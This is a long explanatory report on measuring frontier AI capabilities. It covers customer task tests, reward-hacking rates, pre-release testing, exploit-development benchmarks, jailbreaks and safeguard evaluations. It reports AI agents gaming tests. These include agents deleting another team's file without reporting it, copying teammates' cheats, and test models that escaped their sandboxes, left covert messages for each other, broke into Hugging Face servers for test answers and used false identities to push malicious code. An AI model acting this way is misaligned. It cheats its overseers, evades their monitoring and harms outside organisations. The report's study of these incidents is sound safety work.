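Sometimes the obstacle is trivial. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that an agent may fail a task it is able to do because a website limits its requests or asks it to prove that it is human. When they had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, it forgot where it had stored some login details, but it completed the job after a person stepped in once. A test that allowed no help might have recorded a failure.

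A customer's choices can also make a capable model do a job badly. An assistant can't apply a refund policy it hasn't been given. If a security company uses Claude Fable rather than Mythos, safeguards may block part of its work.

### When the model can do the work but takes a shortcut

Capability is different from disposition, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to repair a program but instead alter the test that checks the repair. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model gets the reward or the passing mark without doing the job.

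The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test puts agents in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It would have passed a test that measured only free space.

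Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test. The table also includes results that InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
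| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are level on the capability index, but Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch AI's tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about a fifth as often as Fable 5.2. A customer who cares about all three has to check each result separately.

Even a low rate of cheating matters to a company that runs many jobs. If those jobs offered as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios do, an agent with a 4.1% rate would almost certainly cheat at least once in 100 runs. At 0.8%, the chance would still be about 55%. Many ordinary jobs probably offer fewer chances to cheat, so these figures are more useful for comparing models than for forecasting how often they will cheat.

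The rates alone also don't prove that the models could have done the work honestly. A weak model might cheat because it has no other way to finish. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) offers better evidence that disposition matters, because its experiments changed what agents saw their teammates do. Across 17 experiments with six frontier models, agents rarely cheated alone, but they cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed as acceptable work. Seeing the cheat doesn't make an agent less able to do the job properly, though it may show the agent a trick it hadn't found.

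Vaid also tested the same cheat under different labels. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most copied it when it was labelled "rejected". The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A company that plans to use a team of agents should therefore test them as a team. If it finds a cheat, it should remove the cheat from the shared record, because marking it as rejected offers little protection.

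### Finding out which cause is at work

Each of these causes calls for a different remedy, so a customer with a disappointing result should try to separate them. The simplest way is to change one condition at a time and run the same cases again:

1. Give the model the missing file, tool or extra time. If the work becomes good, the setting was the problem.
2. Block the shortcut, or state clearly that it is not allowed. If the model now does the job properly, it had the ability and the problem was its disposition.
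3. If the work is still bad, try a stronger model or keep a person on that part of the job. The model probably lacks something the job needs, though another set-up might still bring it out.

The tester could ask the agent directly when Anna would stop qualifying for the tax break. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent lacks the tax knowledge. If the answer was right, the agent had the knowledge but didn't volunteer it, and the tester could add a standing instruction to report any deadline that affects the client. Whether a lack of initiative is a missing ability or a disposition depends partly on how those terms are defined. The tax firm mainly needs to know whether the instruction fixes the problem, and to find out, it needs to test the agent on more cases like Anna's.

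### What a good task evaluation adds

A customer's own test can include things that no outside benchmark contains, such as the customer's rules. Microsoft sells a tool that builds grading criteria from a product's specifications, its safety policies and people's comments on records of earlier runs. Another AI model then applies the criteria, so repeating the test costs little. But Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so the customer should also have people grade a sample and check that the AI grader agrees with them.

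Kryukov and Petrov (2026) provide a good small example, a test for programmers who use the web framework Ruby on Rails. It runs each model three times on each of 21 tasks.

| Model | Runs solved, out of 63 | Cost of all runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |

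These models can't be told apart by accuracy, since a difference of one run out of 63 could easily be luck. But Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5 and took little more than half as long as Opus 5, so a Rails programmer would choose among the three based on cost and speed.

The repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. Fable 5.1's average of 92% doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. Three of its five failures were on the one task, out of 21, that it never solved in three attempts. The other two were on tasks that it solved on another attempt. Running the model again would probably fix those two, but a programmer whose work resembles the unsolved task needs a different solution.

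A test on the real job can also uncover problems that a test of the central skill, in this case programming, would miss. The iPhone app in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment cost about $1,000 to publish. Only $25 of that went on tokens for writing the app, while 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also made up a phone number for the review form.

Customers can act on such results. Epoch AI, for example, removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

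### When a weaker model is the right choice

The bank's comparison of two models by price and clerks' time works for any customer that has measured error rates on its own cases:

cost per item = price of the model's work + (error rate × cost of an error)

In an invented example, a company is choosing between two models to copy details from invoices into a database. The stronger model costs 20 cents per invoice and gets 1% of them wrong, while the weaker one costs 1 cent and gets 2% wrong.

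| Cost of an error | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.25 | $0.11 |
| $50 | $0.70 | $1.01 |

If a clerk notices each error and corrects it for $5, the company should buy the weaker model, even though it makes twice as many mistakes. The stronger model is worth its price only when an error costs more than $19. To choose between them, the company needs to know the costs of its errors, which are hardest to estimate for mistakes nobody notices.

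Real differences in price can be much larger. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 4 cents. None of the cheapest models came close to the best results, so a company with difficult projects of that kind may have to pay for an expensive one. But Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

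Developers sell their models on the same basis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that Fable 5.2 "will not be appreciably better" than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for long, complex or difficult tasks.

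### How much general capability still predicts

More capable models usually do better work, so these cases could all be exceptions. Results on the Remote Labor Index are good evidence of this general trend. When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a client's standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, all higher than any earlier model. The newer agents also had better scaffolds, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

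Brand and Burnham also expect progress on work benchmarks to go together with real usefulness, but they don't estimate how closely. The best available figure is still from Ho and colleagues, whose single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation in benchmark scores on average.

That figure is compatible with Epoch AI's 17-point gap. Suppose that models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that general capability explains 81% of the variation. The typical error in predicting a model's score from its general capability is √0.19 × 25, or about 11 points. For two equally capable models, both predictions can be wrong, so their scores will typically differ by √2 × 11, or about 15 points, and a 17-point gap would not be unusual.

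Under the same assumptions, a model one standard deviation more capable than another should score more than 20 points higher. General capability therefore helps a customer choose between a strong model and a much weaker one, but doesn't help much in choosing between two models near the top. The 81% also comes from benchmarks, most of which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to mark. The share is probably lower for work like Epoch AI's, though nobody seems to have measured it.

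A customer can use the index to draw up a shortlist, then add a cheaper model or two and run all of them on its own cases.

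## Why the measurement is made before release

A customer can wait until a model is on sale and then test it on its own cases. Developers test earlier, and they cover jobs that no customer has asked for. The Frontier Model Forum describes the goal of a capability assessment as finding abilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping someone to build a biological or nuclear weapon or to carry out an advanced cyberattack. The argument for looking before release has four premises:

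1. Once a general model is out, other people choose its uses.
2. Training a model for one thing also produces abilities that nobody aimed at.
3. The harm a model can do depends on the most that a determined user can get from it, and its average on intended tasks doesn't show that.
4. Some responses to a dangerous ability, such as withholding the model or its weights, are open only beforehand.

If all four are true, a developer that waits for user reports will learn of some abilities too late to do much about them.

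### Other people choose the uses

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI choose what to use a language model for. A bank might use one to sort complaints, while another customer could use the same model to break into somebody's computer network.

A developer that sells access over the internet might reply that it can record requests, forbid harmful uses and close accounts. It also has years of records from earlier models, so it may think it knows what people will ask for.

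But those records show what people got from weaker models. If thousands of people asked last year's model to break into a web browser and received useless code, the records would give little cause for worry, even though the next model might succeed at the same request. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic. Engineers with no formal security training asked the new model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no such records, because the model runs on other people's machines.

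If developers left testing to the companies that build products on their models, and each company tested only its own use, nobody would test for hacking until somebody tried to hack with a model. Those companies know their own uses best, but a bank has no reason to check whether the model that sorts its complaints can hack. The developer can't test every use either, but it can test abilities that many uses share and concentrate on the few where a mistake would do the most damage.

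### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known evidence for the second premise is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model. It turned out to be unusually good at attacking software. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

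Finding a flaw in a program is different from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, and the exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, which is a much easier target than a complete browser with all its defences.

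*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also reports this difference on the harder benchmarks ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over, in about 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym tasks solved as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
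| ExploitBench flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models, though the makers of ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately. One kind of test requires a model to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

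AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

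Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to companies that make critical software and to open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became common.

A sceptic could answer that nobody should have been surprised, because developers train their models heavily on programming and a model must understand a flaw to repair it. Anthropic had also tracked hacking skills with benchmarks for some time, so it had considered the possibility. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to see how much security material it contained.

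The premise holds despite these fair points, because it requires only that a developer can't work out the level of an ability from its training plans. Anthropic knew what it had trained the model on, but it had to run the Firefox experiment to find out that the count had gone from 2 to 181.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Carlini and colleagues describe the hacking skills as having "emerged", a word that researchers have argued about for years. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic observed that a language model's overall error falls smoothly as developers make it larger, while particular skills can appear abruptly. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined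 an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and collected dozens of examples.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If an answer counts only when all ten of its parts are right, a model that gets each part right 80% of the time scores 11%, one at 90% scores 35%, and one at 99% scores 90%. As the underlying skill improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the Stanford group found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

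Results on AISI's simulated network follow the same pattern. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and no full takeovers, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. If an attack required 32 steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 90% to 96% would raise the rate of complete takeovers from 3% to 27%.

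Schaeffer has mostly won this part of the dispute, which gave developers the useful method of scoring partial progress. ExploitBench does this by dividing an attack into 16 abilities. All the models tested could trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onwards could also complete some of the next stage, so a developer who tracked the stages would have had some warning before the first full exploit. Researchers now argue more about how accurately a developer can forecast a new model's abilities from those of earlier ones. Partial scores do little to reassure a network's owner, because an attack either gets in or fails.

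Anthropic also seems to use "emerged" differently from Wei, to mean that the skills were unplanned, whether or not they appeared suddenly. A skill can improve gradually over ten generations of models without anyone having aimed for it.

### What a determined user can get

If a model completed an ordinary job only 3 times in 10, most customers would look for another model, but an attacker who can try repeatedly might be satisfied. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

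The average is even less informative when the model is searching for software flaws. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Most runs must have found nothing important, but one such flaw is enough to cause trouble.

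AISI therefore tests models with the developers' filters switched off. Until this summer, it also often gave them open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on a test that went wrong in July, explains that these conditions reflect "what a capable human attacker could do". Getting a model to perform at its best in these tests takes skill.

Such tests may exaggerate the danger. AISI's simulated network had no defenders or security software, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner, so an attacker might not get five attempts. Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers sometimes get only one try with an exploit, so reliability matters to them too. Ordinary users also face safeguards that the testers removed. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks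 it already had access to, and couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

A model's maximum capability is a poor forecast of how much harm it will do, but developers still need to measure it because safeguards sometimes fail. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method worked against the best-defended systems. A developer that has tested a model only with its safeguards on doesn't know what the model could do once jailbroken.

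### Responses that are open only beforehand

Before release, a developer can withhold a model, offer it to a few vetted users, build stronger safeguards, or warn the people whose software is at risk. Safety frameworks tie some of these steps to capability thresholds. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses most of these options, because anyone can copy the weights and the developer can't recall them or prevent further training. Even a safeguard built into the weights may not last. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight biology models was effective, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect.

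A developer that only sells access over the internet can switch the model off, which weakens the case for measuring before release but doesn't remove it. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and an attacker who has used it to find a flaw still knows about the flaw.

Another objection to withholding a model is that it only delays the spread of the model's abilities, because competitors catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Within weeks of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models of that strength would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

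But a few months can help if people use them to fix flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic's rules give them up to 90 days, plus a further 45, before it publishes the details. The total, about four and a half months, is slightly shorter than the delay AISI measured.

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who want to protect themselves. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" after an attack on the company. Carlini and colleagues agree that defenders should benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier security tools, but fear that attackers could gain more at first. Project Glasswing was a compromise that favoured large organisations,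 and a small company with unrepaired software had to wait for somebody else to find its flaws.

### Prices, products and publicity

Developers would have commercial reasons to test their models before release even if none of them could do any harm. A developer has to know how capable a new model is before setting its price and deciding which customers to offer it to. If the new model is no better than a cheaper one the company already sells, the company may have no reason to launch it. High scores also attract customers, and developers usually publish a set of scores on the day of release.

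Commercial reasons for measuring a model before release justify less testing than safety reasons do. A company can lower a price after release, and it has no commercial need to know whether its model could help someone make a poison. Commercial tests also tend to show a model at its best on work that customers will pay for, so a developer could do them thoroughly and still miss every ability that matters for safety.

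Some people suspect that alarming results are also advertising, since a model too dangerous to sell must be powerful. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* describes this suspicion about Mythos Preview, which about 50 companies could use at the time. Critics thought the improvement over earlier models was too small to justify the restriction. Some called it a marketing move, and others guessed that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. They compared it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous. OpenAI published the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it was very weak by later standards.

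Anthropic's account was hard to check in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so the company couldn't describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished reports so that readers could later confirm that the reports had existed. Security experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, but Anthropic was paying them.

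AISI's results are better evidence than Anthropic's own, since a government institute doesn't profit from sales of Claude, and they make it hard to argue that the abilities were invented. Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motives. The company may have worried about attacks, lacked computing power and enjoyed the attention all at once. Developers can also have an incentive to play down a model's abilities, because a finding that it is dangerous may oblige them to delay a profitable release. In either case, results from outside testers are worth more than the developer's own.

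### METR's objection that release is too late

METR accepts that developers should test before release, but objects to making release the deadline for testing. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, compares the usual practice with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those products mainly endanger their users, so testing them before sale makes sense. METR thinks a powerful AI model is more like a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory, which can harm the public without ever becoming a product.

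METR describes several ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse a model that the public doesn't know exists. The model itself could pursue goals that nobody gave it, while staff are using it or even during training.

The stages also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. Taking a model off the market ends the risk from outside users, and forbidding staff to use it ends the risk from internal use. But stopping training doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. On this view, the fourth premise applies well before release. A developer that doesn't want to guard a dangerous set of weights has to decide that before training the model.

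METR therefore wants developers to forecast abilities before training, and to test for dangerous ones before using a model widely inside the company. It also asks for better security and monitoring, and for more openness about models that the public can't use. Internal use can begin long before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, now require developers to plan for the risks of internal use.

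### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several incidents of the kind METR had warned about took place. The most serious began at OpenAI in July, when the company was running ExploitGym on several models without the filters that protect its products, to estimate the most they could do. The models had no permission to use the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in a service for installing software, got online, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

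The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a rule that required tests only before release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) explains what went wrong. Copies of the model that were meant to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages. Of the tasks they discussed during the attack, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the copies rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. Most had already got the answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they got it.

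OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. A team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI identified the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public, then paused some of its training and locked away the research model.

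Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had found three cases of its own, in which Claude models under test had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models had been set hacking exercises and told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but that an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The three cases occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one run in 23,500.

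AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so nothing had escaped, but in 10 of 122 runs agents had acted against real people or organisations. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, was responsible in nine of those ten runs, about a fifth of its 43 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also found that some tasks had been set up wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution.

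These incidents support METR's position on timing, but they also raise a problem for the third premise. Testers remove a model's safeguards to find the most it can do, and those safeguards help keep it under control. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

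OpenAI's agents had already found ways onto the internet during training, so giving up the tests would not have solved the problem. Better containment and monitoring would have helped more. OpenAI calculates that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

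### Moving the tests earlier

Eleven days later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) took a position close to METR's. It argues that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI wants to help the industry agree on better practices, which could later become formal standards, but isn't asking for binding rules.

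In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same month, recommended giving independent evaluators employee-like access so they can see how developers use their models internally.

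*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more specific rule. A developer would file a fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed time before using the model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90. Training could continue during the wait, partly because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would have given Anthropic's testers time with Mythos Preview before their colleagues began to use it. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of training and testing, both of which the rule allows.

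## Finding the most a model can do

A test made before release has to come close to measuring the most a model can do, which an average score can understate. In June 2026, Anthropic measured how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model. Over roughly 30 attempts each, Claude Opus 4.7 made the training 51 times faster on average, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 33 times. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements because it judged the result good enough. But its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so Anthropic concluded that the newer model probably had the ability but used it less consistently.

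Opus 4.7 has the better average, so a customer who plans to run the model once should choose it. But somebody could run Opus 4.8 many times and keep the best result, so a developer who worries about what that person could do with it should treat the two models as nearly equal.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of its attempts. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is

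1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Repeated attempts only help an attacker who can tell which one worked, which is usually easy with a break-in and much harder with a recipe for a poison.

The attempts also have to be independent, and an average over many tasks doesn't show whether they are. A model that scores 5% on a set of 20 tasks may have a 5% chance on every task, or it may always solve one task and never solve the other 19. Given 50 attempts at each task, it would solve about 18 of the 20 in the first case and still only one in the second. Testers can tell the two cases apart by running every task several times and reporting the results for each task.

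Failures need a calculation of their own. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, its true success rate p may still be above zero, because the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If the success rate were 9.5%, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so 30 failures provide little reassurance. A tester would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and even at that rate an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

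Tests of long tasks rarely include many runs because each run costs too much. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues argue that testers need large samples only to estimate an average, and that a few well-funded runs, with a person removing irrelevant obstacles, can show that a task is possible. They accept that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and recommend also reporting the success rate per dollar or the chance of success within a stated number of attempts.

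### Tests with and without safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term maximal capability evaluation for a test meant to find the upper limit of a potentially harmful ability. Its counterpart, the safeguard evaluation, measures how much of that ability people can still access with safeguards on.

| | Maximal capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the upper limit and work out which safeguards the model needs | Find out how well the safeguards work and guide decisions about release |
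| Timing | After the model has learned to follow instructions, before the developer adds safeguards | After the developer adds safeguards, and again after changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards |
| Tools | Fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds | Mainly prompts |
| Human involvement | More likely | More often automated, so that others can repeat the test |

Even for tests of maximal capability, the Forum advises testers to have a particular kind of attacker in mind, rather than one with unlimited resources. The attacker might be a customer who abuses paid access, or a thief who has the weights but little computing power or data for fine-tuning. A developer that has modelled only the customer should therefore be careful about using the result to judge the danger from theft.

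In a safeguard evaluation, the tester has to know that a failure came from the safeguards and not from the model's lack of skill. So for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, then paid people to try to get past the safeguards. In a public contest with similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, contestants made about 100,000 attempts. They found two jailbreaks that worked on a single task each and none that worked on everything. However, they couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or go back a step after a block, as real attackers might.

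AISI got further with Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. AISI was still working on the method when Anthropic released the model, so these results show only what a few days of skilled work could achieve.

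In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain why developers should publish safety results from both before and after they add safeguards. A model that agrees to every dangerous request may still be harmless if it doesn't know enough to help. Refusing every such request may not make a model safe, since somebody could steal the weights or train the refusals away. Readers need both results to tell these situations apart.

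They reviewed what companies had published and found that few had tested their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its reasoning model o1. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although customers could fine-tune some versions of that model without restrictions on the training data. Meta had described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models in them still refused some requests. Scores from such a test are hard to use because a failure could reflect either inability or refusal, and the model tested isn't the product people will get.

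### One model with two sets of scores

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest current example, since each pair has the same weights and therefore the same capability. ExploitBench divides a software attack into 16 steps. The safeguards flagged Fable 5 in 407 of 410 runs on this benchmark, after 27 turns on average. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 takes over after a flag. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5's hacking performance as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, which completed 5.56 steps on average, compared with 10.75 for Mythos 5.

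The gap is smaller when most of a test lies outside the blocked fields. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, many in engineering or computational biology, that a model works on by typing commands. Anthropic reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the 5-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. Safeguards are the likely cause, though chance may account for part of the gap.

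Anthropic gave a few outside testers, including METR and AISI, access to Mythos 5 before release. Testers who had only Fable 5 had to decide how to count the questions that it refused or passed to Opus 4.8. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, describes what four of them did:

- Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8, which replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks, and published a blended score.
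- Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with help from Opus 4.8 and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Its rank dropped from 2nd to 94th.
- The testers behind Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, of which it passed 22.8%, from those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, where the pass rate was 17.6%.
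- ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test, because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. Almost 38 points of the 93% came from Opus 4.8's answers, and the 56% counts every refusal as a wrong answer. Scoring only the questions that Fable 5 answered itself would be better, but the safeguards block questions in some subjects more than others, so the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. Testing Mythos 5 would have given a cleaner result. The two published scores are the right ones for a company that wants to use Fable 5 in a chemistry lab, because they show how the product performs with and without the fallback.

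The safeguards may also change after release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time and brought it back with an additional hacking filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the returned model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's programming benchmark, roughly 10 points less than in June. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the filter, which also flags harmless programming requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. Scores on Mercor's tests of professional services barely moved. Someone who saw only the programming scores might conclude that the model had become less capable.

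### Ways to bring out more

Developers usually start by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they train to be helpful without training it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5 for its expert trials in biology and chemistry. It was an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic expected to be about as capable as the final model but didn't compare with it directly. This version still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to hold back, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thought this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

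Testers can also fine-tune a model on examples of success, or have a program search for the best prompt. Anthropic tried both methods on tests of whether a model can complete a second task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5 had scored below Mythos Preview, but with this help its results approached those Mythos Preview had achieved without it. A tester who helped only one of the models would have got the comparison wrong, so a baseline should record how much effort went into each result.

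A scaffold can be as simple as a message. In one version of ExploitBench, the scaffold sent a message to keep trying whenever the model stopped with turns left and without full control of the program. This raised Mythos 5's average from 10.44 steps to 10.75, or 3%. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured a rise from 11.80 to 12.61, or 7%. Both gains are small compared with the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The message might help more with a model that stops early, as Opus 4.8 did when it was speeding up the training code.

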